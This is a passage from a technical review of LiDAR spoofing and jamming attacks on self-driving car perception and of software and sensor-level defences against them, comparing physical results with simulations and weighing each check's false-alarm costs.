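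Removing points does not require this precision. When a false pulse replaces the true echo from a pedestrian, the pedestrian loses a point, no matter where the false point appears. An attacker can therefore flood the receiver with pulses without knowing when the sensor fires. Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues used this method to remove more than 5,000 points from an area of 10 by 10 metres, enough to hide five cars. Removal methods that move each point to a chosen distance fail on the newer sensors for the same reason that injected shapes do.

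Pulse fingerprinting makes removal harder too. The sensor sends two pulses for each measurement, changes the interval between them and accepts only echoes with the matching interval. The flooding attack from the first study succeeded only 2.1% of the time against it. In 2025, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues adapted the attack and tested it on two commercial sensors with fingerprinting. Within an area 20° wide and 16° high, it removed 100% of the points from one sensor and 96% from the other. When they widened the area to 60°, the rates fell to 90% and 38%.

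The attack worked because some of the many false pulses happened to have an acceptable interval. Such chance matches can erase an object, but attackers can't use them to create a fake car because they can't choose where each false point will appear.

Manufacturers introduced both features to stop LiDARs on neighbouring vehicles from interfering with each other, not to resist attackers. Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues warn that the features may protect less well than earlier researchers expected. A more elaborate fingerprint would help, but it needs more pulses. The extra pulses increase the laser power that could reach people's eyes, unless the manufacturer weakens each pulse and accepts a shorter range.

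### A false wall at 60 km/h

At long range, an attacker has to keep the light on a small, moving sensor. At 100 metres, an aiming error of 1° puts the light about 1.7 metres off target. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues built a system that could follow a car from 110 metres away, and tested it on a private road at speeds of up to 60 km/h.

For injection, they used an older 32-laser sensor with a predictable pattern and kept the false wall at a fixed position on the road. The table gives the average result at 60 km/h:

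| Distance from car to wall | False points | Angle covered |
|---|---|---|
| 50–60 m | 248 | 3.1° |
| 40–50 m | 623 | 8.1° |
| 30–40 m | 897 | 10.2° |
| 20–30 m | 1,016 | 10.4° |
| 10–20 m | 676 | 6.6° |
| 0–10 m | 410 | 4.7° |

The false wall covered a smaller angle at shorter distances, although a real wall would have covered a larger one. If the angles are horizontal, the false wall was about 4.6 metres wide at 25 metres. A real wall of that width would cover about 17° at 15 metres and 49° at 5 metres, but the false one covered 6.6° and 4.7°.

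Sato, Suzuki and colleagues argue that hard braking would be inevitable, because the wall had over 1,000 points at about 20 metres, the braking distance at 60 km/h. But they don't say how often a detector reported an obstacle in this test, and automated driving software wasn't controlling the car.

They tested the effect on driving separately, with a small vehicle running the Autoware software. It accelerated to at most 15 km/h, a limit set by the test road, then stopped in front of the false wall and stayed there during the attack. Zhang and colleagues cite this work as evidence that a wall of 1,000 points is enough to trigger emergency braking, but they combine the stop in this test with the point count from the other test.

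The test was also easier to pass than one with PointPillars would have been, because the vehicle's software grouped nearby points into obstacles by distance. No trained network had to recognise a car, so a wall was enough. Yahia and colleagues' mirror experiment is better evidence about trained detectors because their car used CenterPoint, but the car drove at only 8 km/h.

### Hiding a pedestrian at the same speed

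The removal tests at 60 km/h also covered newer sensors. On a sensor with randomised timing but no fingerprinting, the flooding attack hid a pedestrian at least 96% of the time at 20 to 70 metres, and 85% of the time at less than 20 metres. The car's speed made no clear difference.

Against a sensor with fingerprinting, the adapted attack succeeded 100% of the time beyond 40 metres, 87% at 30 to 40 metres and 50% at 20 to 30 metres. The last figure may show no effect, because the detector missed the pedestrian 51% of the time at that distance even without an attack. The evidence is strongest at 50 to 70 metres, where the detector always found the pedestrian without the attack and never did with it.

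The team also ran a removal test with the Autoware vehicle, at up to 5 km/h. The vehicle normally stopped 7 metres before an inflatable car, but during the attack it drove into the car.

### Clusters behind a real car

Hallyburton and colleagues tested the frustum attack with a VLP-16 and a spoofing device behind a target car. They could move a cluster of false points step by step away from the car and back, always in line with it. They then repeated the experiment with the car moving. The sensor and the device were stationary in both experiments. According to Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, the device was at most 5 metres from the sensor.

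This confirms that false points can appear behind a solid car at a distance the attacker chooses, which is the physical step the attack depends on most. It also shows that the cluster can move smoothly enough to resemble a track. But Hallyburton and colleagues only predict that Frustum PointNet "would" move the real car's box to these points, and the detection rates come from edited KITTI scans.

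They acknowledge that no one had fully demonstrated the attack while both the device and the target were moving. They also considered attacks from outside the line between the two cars infeasible with the aiming equipment of the time. The 2025 tracking system makes aiming less of an obstacle, but Sato, Suzuki and colleagues used it to fake a wall on an open road and to hide objects. They didn't try to place a cluster behind a moving car.

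### Sensors that check their own echoes

Nonaka, Matsuno and colleagues (2026), in *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit*, presented a sensor chip with a stronger fingerprint. For each measurement, the sensor randomly chooses both the interval between two pulses (Δt) and the ratio of their strengths (ρ). It accepts a received pair only if the measured values, Δt′ and ρ′, are close enough to both:

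|Δt′ − Δt| ≤ τ and |ρ′ − ρ| ≤ ε

where τ and ε are the permitted errors. A real surface doesn't disturb the ratio. If the pulses leave with strengths of 5 and 3 and the surface returns a tenth of the light, the echoes have strengths of 0.5 and 0.3, and the ratio is the same. A false pair now has to match two random values. If it had a 20% chance of matching the interval and an independent 10% chance of matching the ratio, only 2% of the false pairs would pass.

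Nonaka and colleagues flooded their prototype with false pulses while it scanned a pedestrian 40 metres away. The sensor lost all the measurements without the fingerprint but kept 73% of them with it, and the pedestrian was visible again.

The result is promising but preliminary. The team worked indoors and tested only removal. They applied the fingerprint to the data afterwards, using two scans at different laser strengths, so the chip hasn't yet done the check in real time. An attacker who relayed the sensor's own pulses, as Petit and colleagues did in 2015, could preserve both the interval and the ratio. Nonaka and colleagues say such attacks need other defences.

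*Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* takes a different approach, recovering the true echoes from the full light signal that the sensor measures before reducing each direction to a point. The true echo is often still in that signal, beside stronger false pulses. The false pulses reach several receivers in the same pattern, while true echoes differ, so a neural network can learn to separate them. On a production-ready sensor, the method recovered 92% of the hidden vehicles in static tests and 73% while driving. Most sensors discard the full signal, so existing vehicles couldn't adopt this method through a software update alone.

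### How the simulations compare

| Simulated attack | What it assumes | Closest physical result |
|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | Up to 200 points in the shape of a car, 5–8 m ahead | Over 6,000 points in chosen shapes on a VLP-16, with nothing moving |
| Hallyburton and colleagues | Up to 200 points, as far as 30 m behind a real car | Movable clusters behind one car, with sensor and device static |
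| Zhang and colleagues, phantom moves with the car | 100–1,000 points in the shape of a vehicle for 3.2 seconds | Replayed objects in *PLA-LiDAR*, with both vehicles at similar speeds |
| Zhang and colleagues, phantom on the road | The same points as the car approaches | A plain wall of about 250–1,000 points at 60 km/h |

Attacks on real sensors can now produce roughly as many points as these simulations assume. Even the 500 to 1,000 points in the hardest ATLAS setting are close to what Sato, Suzuki and colleagues measured at 60 km/h between 10 and 50 metres. But the count they measured changed fourfold as the car approached, while ATLAS starts every scan with the same points and removes only those that real objects hide.

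The assumption about shape is much less certain. Zhang and colleagues' attacker relies on published scan patterns, which are of little use if the sensor randomises its timing. Their phantoms have the exact outline of a recorded vehicle, but physical experiments have produced chosen shapes mainly on sensors without randomised timing. The simulated success rates therefore apply best to vehicles with older sensors. To estimate the rates for newer sensors, an experimenter could add a random error of a metre or more to the distance of each false point, delete some of the points, and run the same detectors again.

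These limits apply to attacks with light. In *Anywhere, Any-Stymie*, Hallyburton and Pajic (2026) altered a LiDAR's internal software in a closed test with the manufacturer's support. On an autonomous vehicle, the altered software added false people and removed a real obstacle from the point data. Because it changed the points after the sensor had processed the echoes, neither randomised timing nor fingerprinting would have stopped it.

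## Which checks detect injected clusters, and which miss them?

Software can expose many false clusters by checking whether they obey physical rules, such as that a solid car blocks light. In their designers' tests, CARLO, Shadow-Catcher and 3D-TC2 each caught roughly 94% to 98% of false cars placed a few metres ahead. CARLO and Shadow-Catcher did far worse when Hallyburton and colleagues put the cluster behind a real car, which hides the evidence these checks rely on. Every check also rejects some real objects, which can be more dangerous than accepting a false one. These checks work on the finished point cloud, whereas pulse randomisation and fingerprinting act inside the sensor.

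### Free space and blocked light

Sun and colleagues designed CARLO to enforce the occlusion rule that detectors ignore. It tests every box the detector outputs, so the detector needs no retraining. In the earlier example, a false car 7 metres ahead has 60 points where a real car would return about 2,260, and about 2,200 pulses pass through it.

CARLO begins with a quick count of the points in line with the box:

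g = points behind the box / all points in front of, inside and behind the box

A real car blocks most pulses, so its g is low. In the example, about 750 of the passing pulses hit the road inside the false car's box and the other 1,450 land behind the box, which gives a g of 64%. Road points make this count unreliable. Once Sun and colleagues allowed for errors in the detector's boxes, the g values of real and false cars overlapped.

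CARLO therefore accepts boxes with a very low g, rejects boxes with a very high g, and gives the rest a slower test. The slower test divides the box into cubes 25 centimetres wide and calculates the share of cubes that pulses have crossed. This share separated KITTI's real cars from 600 rendered false ones with no overlap. The slower test takes about 100 milliseconds per car and the quick count takes about 5. CARLO, which uses both, averages 8.5 milliseconds per car.

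In Sun and colleagues' tests, CARLO reduced the average success rate of their attack to 5.5%. At least 99.5% of the boxes it rejected were false. PointPillars became slightly more accurate on KITTI because CARLO removed ordinary false detections, such as a flower bed detected as a car.

These results apply to false cars 5 to 8 metres away. At 30 metres, only about 123 pulses would hit the rear of a real car, so 60 false points could block half of them and 123 could block them all. Hallyburton and colleagues found that naive clusters at this distance succeeded about as often with CARLO as without it. With 200 points, CARLO was hardly better than guessing.

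False pedestrians are hard to tell from real ones even at close range. Hau and colleagues rebuilt CARLO and tested it on false pedestrians 6 metres ahead. The values of g for real and false pedestrians overlapped between 0.5 and 0.8. The slower test didn't help, because a pedestrian's box is so small that the points occupy most of its cubes. For most pedestrians, the share of free cubes was zero whether they had all their points or only 60.

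*Exorcising "Wraith"* (Xiao, Pan and colleagues, 2023) replaced fixed rules with a small network that learns how dense a car's points should be at each distance. The network scores each vertical column of points inside a detected box, and the software rejects the object if most columns look false. In most of their tests, this removed at least 70% of the false cars, while the best earlier defence removed less than 30% for a similar loss of accuracy. That is far below the removal rate Sun and colleagues reported for CARLO. The difference may be partly because Xiao and colleagues tested three kinds of attack, including one that uses a physical object.

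CARLO did worse in another repetition, which Cho, Cao and colleagues (2023) ran on nuScenes in *ADoPT*. It raised an alarm in 48.0% of scans with a dense false car and in 47.2% of unaltered scans. If an alarm about any object counts, CARLO would have flagged about 47% of the attacked scans without detecting the false car, so it caught almost none of the false cars. For the sparse false cars it was designed to detect, the figures were 54.4% and 47.9%. The nuScenes sensor has 32 lasers instead of KITTI's 64, so thresholds that suit KITTI may not suit nuScenes scans.

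### The front view

SVF, Sun and colleagues' other defence, changes the detector itself. The modified detector first converts the scan to the front view, where the gaps in a sparse false car are easy to see. A network then estimates the probability that each point belongs to a vehicle, and the detector adds this score to the point's data before 3D detection.

The two detectors that combined views without this step had made little use of the front view. SVF makes this less likely because its network must score every point. With SVF, Sun and colleagues measured an average attack success rate of 2.3%, less than half the rate with CARLO. Clusters they had optimised against Apollo scored below 0.08 on average, while real vehicles scored about 0.73.

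SVF requires retraining the detectors and made them less accurate. For moderate-difficulty cars in KITTI, average precision fell by 2.8 percentage points for PointPillars and 2.0 for PointRCNN. Sun and colleagues think better training could recover the loss.

### Shadows

Hau and colleagues examined 607 objects in 120 KITTI scenes by hand and found an empty shadow behind 98.3% of them. Their check, Shadow-Catcher, works in four steps:

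1. It draws lines from the sensor past the corners of the detected box to mark the sides of the expected shadow.
2. It calculates the shadow's length from the height of the object (h), the height of the sensor (H) and the distance to the far end of the object (d).
3. It collects any points in this region up to 20 centimetres above the road and gives each one a weight.
4. It flags the object if the average weight, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, exceeds 0.2.

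The length is

l = dh / (H − h)

A car 1.5 metres tall, with its far end 11 metres from a sensor mounted at 1.7 metres, casts a shadow 82.5 metres long. A pedestrian 1.7 metres tall would cast an infinitely long shadow, so the program sets a maximum length.

Points close behind the object and near the middle of the shadow get the highest weights, because noise is more common at the edges. Many of the pulses that passed through the false car at 7 metres hit the road in the highest-weighted area.

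Shadow-Catcher's average score doesn't depend on the number of points in a shadow, so one stray point in the worst place can give a real object nearly the maximum score. Shadow-Catcher therefore examines flagged shadows again. Pulses that pass through a false object usually leave several dense groups of points in its shadow, while a real object's shadow contains few or none. A classifier trained on these differences separates false objects from real ones whose shadows contain added points.

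Hau and colleagues tested the method on 600 scenes with a false car, pedestrian or cyclist 5 to 8 metres ahead. It flagged 94% of the false objects and 6.9% of the real ones, and took an average of 3 to 21 milliseconds per object. Unlike CARLO, it worked about as well for pedestrians as for cars. But the researchers used KITTI's annotated boxes, which are more accurate than a detector's.

They consider the method reliable only up to 10 metres. Beyond that distance, an attacker with 200 points could fill a pedestrian's outline and leave a convincing shadow. The 200-point limit is out of date for some older sensors, since Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues have injected more than 6,000 points into one with 16 lasers. If false points replace every true echo within a car's outline, the space behind them is empty, as it would be behind a real car. Sun and colleagues concede that about 1,500 well-placed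 points would probably be indistinguishable from a real car, and recommend emergency braking in that case.

### When a real car hides the evidence

Hallyburton and colleagues rebuilt CARLO, SVF and Shadow-Catcher and tested them against frustum attacks. They used clusters of 10, 60, 100 or 200 points, placed 5, 9, 12 or 16 metres behind a real car, with nearly 25,000 attempts per defence. The table shows how many successful attacks still worked after the check, and how many real objects Shadow-Catcher rejected:

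| Detector | Attacks that survived CARLO | Attacks that survived Shadow-Catcher | Real objects that Shadow-Catcher rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frustum ConvNet | 100% | 80.7% | 70.3% |
| Frustum PointNet | 99.8% | 57.8% | 96.9% |
| AVOD | 100% | 84.9% | 72.9% |
| EPNet | 99.9% | 90.5% | 64.4% |
| PointPillars | 100% | 91.0% | 68.0% |

CARLO did best with PIXOR, where 92.3% of the attacks survived. SVF needs retraining, so the team tested it only with PointPillars, where 90.3% survived.

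Geometry explains most of this. Suppose a real car is 25 metres away and the false points are at 32 metres. If the sensor is 1.7 metres above the road, the real car would hide all but about the top 5 centimetres of a same-sized car at 32 metres. Few pulses get that far, so CARLO finds hardly any points behind the false car's box and hardly any free space inside it. A real car in that position would also normally return few points because of the car in front.

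The false car also has the shadow expected of a real object, because the real car already blocks the pulses that would have reached the road behind the false one. Hau and colleagues had found the same weakness in their own tests, where most of the false objects that Shadow-Catcher missed stood in areas without road points.

In the front view, the false points lie among the real car's points, so SVF's network probably scores them as part of a vehicle. Their range is wrong, but the network evidently gave range too little weight.

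The false car's twenty points at door height are still suspicious. A real car in that position would return almost no points, because the car in front would block the pulses. CARLO counts the pulses that continue beyond a box but doesn't check whether they could have reached it. Shadow-Catcher looks for points behind the real car, but only up to 20 centimetres above the road.

All of these attacks placed the cluster behind the target, so the results don't apply to clusters in front of a real car. At 18 metres, the rear of a real car would block about 340 pulses. If the false car had 20 points, about 94% of those pulses would pass through it and hit the real car or the road, so CARLO should catch many such clusters.

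Hallyburton and colleagues designed the attack and had to rebuild the defences themselves because no source code was available. An error in the rebuilt defences could have made the attack look stronger. This seems unlikely for CARLO and SVF, since both stopped most naive clusters at close range, as in the original paper. Yulong Cao and Z. Morley Mao also worked on both the original paper and Hallyburton's.

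The evidence on Shadow-Catcher is much less clear. Hau and colleagues reported that it rejected 6.9% of real objects, while the rebuilt version rejected 64% to 97%. Hallyburton and colleagues say the original study tuned its settings on the test data, used annotated boxes and tried only three selections of false points in 200 scenes. The rebuilt version's many false alarms could come from errors in a detector's boxes, which move the expected shadow, or from a mistake in the rebuilding, and these results don't show which. In every row of the table, the rebuilt check was more likely to reject a real object than a false one. Running the original code on a detector's own boxes would help settle this.

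### Agreement with the camera

*Seeing is Not Always Believing* (Liu and Park, 2021) presented LIFE, which compares LiDAR data with stereo camera images. According to Hallyburton and colleagues, it has three parts. The first projects the objects detected by the LiDAR into the image and compares them with those detected by the cameras. The second selects distinctive points in the camera images, calculates their 3D positions and looks for LiDAR points there. The third predicts what each sensor should record next and compares the prediction with the actual data.

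LIFE is suited to detecting naive injection, in which the image shows an empty road. Hallyburton and colleagues argue that it would miss a frustum attack, but they didn't test this. They expect the object comparison to fail because the false car projects onto a real one, and the prediction test to fail because it also compares flat images. They add that Liu and Park themselves describe injected points behind or very near existing objects as a common cause of failure.

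The argument is weaker for the comparison of individual points. Two cameras can measure the distance to a point on the real car. If they measure 25 metres and the LiDAR records 32 metres in the same direction, the measurements disagree. Hallyburton and colleagues reply that LIFE checks only a few points and that the false ones would lie where it doesn't check.

That depends on how many points LIFE checks and which echo the LiDAR keeps. Suppose 20 false points replace 20 of the real car's 238, and LIFE checks 10 random directions on the car. The chance that at least one check hits a false point is

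1 − (218/238)^10 ≈ 58%

A single mismatch might not trigger an alarm, since calibration errors also cause mismatches. But only an experiment can show how often LIFE would miss the attack.

### Motion over time

*Temporal Consistency Checks to Detect LiDAR Spoofing Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (You, Hau and Demetriou, 2021) describes 3D-TC2, a check based on the fact that a real car doesn't normally appear suddenly 8 metres ahead. A network called MotionNet uses the previous 20 scans to predict a top-down map of the current scene, with a label such as "vehicle" or "background" in each cell. 3D-TC2 places the detector's boxes on this map and flags an object if the most common label inside its box differs from the detector's label.

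The researchers inserted false objects into 362 nuScenes scans. The table shows the share of successful false detections that 3D-TC2 caught:

| False object | With PointPillars | With SECOND |
|---|---|---|
| Car | 98.6% | 98.3% |
| Pedestrian | 56.9% | 47.5% |
| Cyclist | 95.0% | 45.8% |

The 3D-TC2 paper attributes the method's poor results for small objects to MotionNet, which correctly classifies only about 77% of pedestrians and 19% of cyclists. Cho and colleagues later found that 3D-TC2 also raised an alarm in about 20% of unaltered scans.

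Cho and colleagues' own method, ADoPT, doesn't need a detector's boxes. It estimates how points have moved in earlier scans, requiring neighbouring points to move together, and shifts the old points to where they should be now. It then groups the old and new points together into clusters. It flags any cluster with no old points, since nothing in the earlier scans accounts for it. In their tests, ADoPT caught over 85% of the attacks and raised false alarms in under 10% of unaltered scans.

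A phantom can easily acquire a history, though. The scans in nuScenes are a twentieth of a second apart, so after one second a steady phantom is present in all 20 scans that MotionNet uses. You et al. tested only false objects that appeared in a single scan and left longer attacks to future work. ATLAS would be a harder test because Zhang et al. keep each phantom in place for 3.2 seconds and, in half of the datasets, let the car approach it naturally.

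Hallyburton and colleagues didn't test either method against frustum attacks. A sudden jump from 25 to 32 metres should fail 3D-TC2, because the new box would lie entirely on background cells. A slow drift might pass 3D-TC2, as it can pass a tracker's gate. If a 4-metre-long car box moves less than 2 metres from its predicted position, more than half of it still covers vehicle cells.

These checks can also flag a child who steps out from behind a parked van, because the child has no history in earlier scans.

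### Measuring the distance again

The frustum attack works because a single image doesn't give the distance, so a second measurement of distance is the most direct answer. Stereo cameras can provide one. For the pair in the earlier example, half a metre apart with a focal length of 720 pixels, an error of e pixels in an object's shift between the two images causes a distance error of about

Δr ≈ r²e / (720 × 0.5)

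A half-pixel error in stereo matching produces a depth error of 0.9 metres at 25 metres, 3.5 metres at 50 metres and 7.8 metres at 75 metres. A false shift of 7 metres would therefore be obvious at 25 metres but easy to miss at 75. Hallyburton and colleagues found that the attack generally works better on distant cars, where stereo is less accurate. Radar measures distance directly from the delay of a radio echo, so its error doesn't grow in this way.

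Even a perfect measurement wouldn't expose every frustum attack. Suppose that the real car is at 25 metres and the second sensor measures this correctly:

| Cars in the detector's output | Does the second measurement contradict it? |
|---|---|
| One, at 32 m | Yes, because the visible car is at 25 m |
| Two, at 18 m and 25 m | Yes, because a car at 18 m would hide the other |
| Two, at 25 m and 32 m | No, because the nearer car could hide the other |

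The comparison is therefore most useful against translation outcomes, such as those with Frustum PointNet. With AVOD, where the false car is behind the real one, the software would also have to check whether a hidden car could return so many points.

Attackers can falsify stereo distances too. In *Illusion of Depth*, Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues (2026) used simple repeating patterns to disrupt the matching of the two images. On a commercial stereo camera, the patterns made obstacles appear up to 20 metres farther away or 12 metres closer. A half-second attack triggered emergency braking in a real driving test, and existing defences didn't stop it. The method also affected a system that combines stereo with LiDAR.

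An attacker would have to shift both measurements to the same distance at the same time to pass a stereo check. Causing a false alarm is easier because it requires attacking only one sensor. If the car then discards the LiDAR's correct detection, the check helps the attacker hide a real obstacle.

Another car could measure the scene from a different angle. In a press release reprinted by Power Systems Design, Miroslav Pajic, who co-wrote the frustum attack paper, suggests having nearby cars share some of their data. A car in the next lane might detect that the road behind the target is empty. But cars that share data can also pass on false positions, which caused unnecessary braking in the CARLA tests described earlier.

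### The cost of rejecting real objects

A check that deletes a real pedestrian from the detector's output can cause a collision. Later work on hiding objects by You et al. describes missing a real object as more dangerous than adding a phantom, because it is more likely to kill someone. Street-crossing simulations by Nascimento et al. support this, since missed vehicles raised the odds of a collision more than phantoms did.

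An attacker can also exploit a check to make it reject real cars. Hallyburton and colleagues tried this against CARLO by adding 200 random points behind real cars, which raises g, the share of points that lie behind the car. The rear of a car returns about 1,100 points at 10 metres, so g would rise only to about 15%. At 50 metres it returns about 44, and g would be 82%. The added points made CARLO reject more than 40% of the real cars at that distance. The true rate may be lower, because a sensor that records one echo per direction couldn't capture all 200 points within the car's outline. Shadow-Catcher's second step withstood attempts to make it reject real objects with up to 200 added points, but Hau and colleagues didn't test the larger numbers of points that attackers can now inject.

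Xiao and colleagues argue that a small share of wrong rejections is tolerable because tracking fills the gaps. They cite a common camera system that starts a track after 6 detections in a row and deletes it after 60 misses. If a check wrongly rejected a new pedestrian in 6.9% of scans, independently each time, the tracker would need 7.8 scans on average to start a track, a delay of less than two scans. At a rate of 70%, which the rebuilt Shadow-Catcher had with some detectors, it would need about 1,960 scans, or more than three minutes at ten scans a second.

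The errors aren't independent, however. Shadow-Catcher wrongly flags real objects mainly when a larger object behind them returns points in their shadow. Someone standing in front of a lorry could therefore fail the check in every scan. Hau and colleagues consider this less serious because the car would still detect the lorry, but a car stopping for the lorry might stop too late to avoid hitting the person.

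Sun and colleagues point out that every real car CARLO wrongly rejected was at least 40 metres away, and say these errors wouldn't affect immediate driving. That is reasonable in a town, but at 90 km/h a car covers 40 metres in 1.6 seconds and needs about 45 metres to brake.

None of these studies sets a maximum false-alarm rate for a car, but a rough limit follows from how rare attacks are. Let s be the number of false objects per real object, d the share of false objects that the check catches, and k the harm of ignoring a real object divided by the harm of reacting to a false one. If the car ignores everything that the check flags, the check does more good than harm only when its false-alarm rate a satisfies

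a < sd / k

In Nascimento and colleagues' simulations, missed vehicles added about 3.4 times as much to the odds of a collision as phantoms did. Using that ratio as k, if one object in 10,000 is false and the check catches 95% of the false ones, it can wrongly reject at most about one real object in 36,000 before it adds more risk than it removes. The simulated scenario had no following car, so k may be lower in traffic, but even with k = 1 the limit would be about one in 10,500.

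If each test scan contained one false car and four real ones, CARLO's published precision corresponds to about one wrong rejection per 840 real cars. Shadow-Catcher's rate is 6.9%, or about one in 14. Both rates are well above the limit, although tracking would make many isolated errors harmless. A higher rate would be acceptable on a route where attacks were common.

The car could slow down gently while it collects more scans of a flagged object, rather than ignore it. This does little harm if the object is false and keeps some protection if it is real. You et al. recommend prioritizing collision avoidance when 3D-TC2 may be wrong, and suggest using it after an incident to find false objects in the recorded scans. If it were used only for that, a false alarm would take up some of an investigator's time but wouldn't affect how the car drives.
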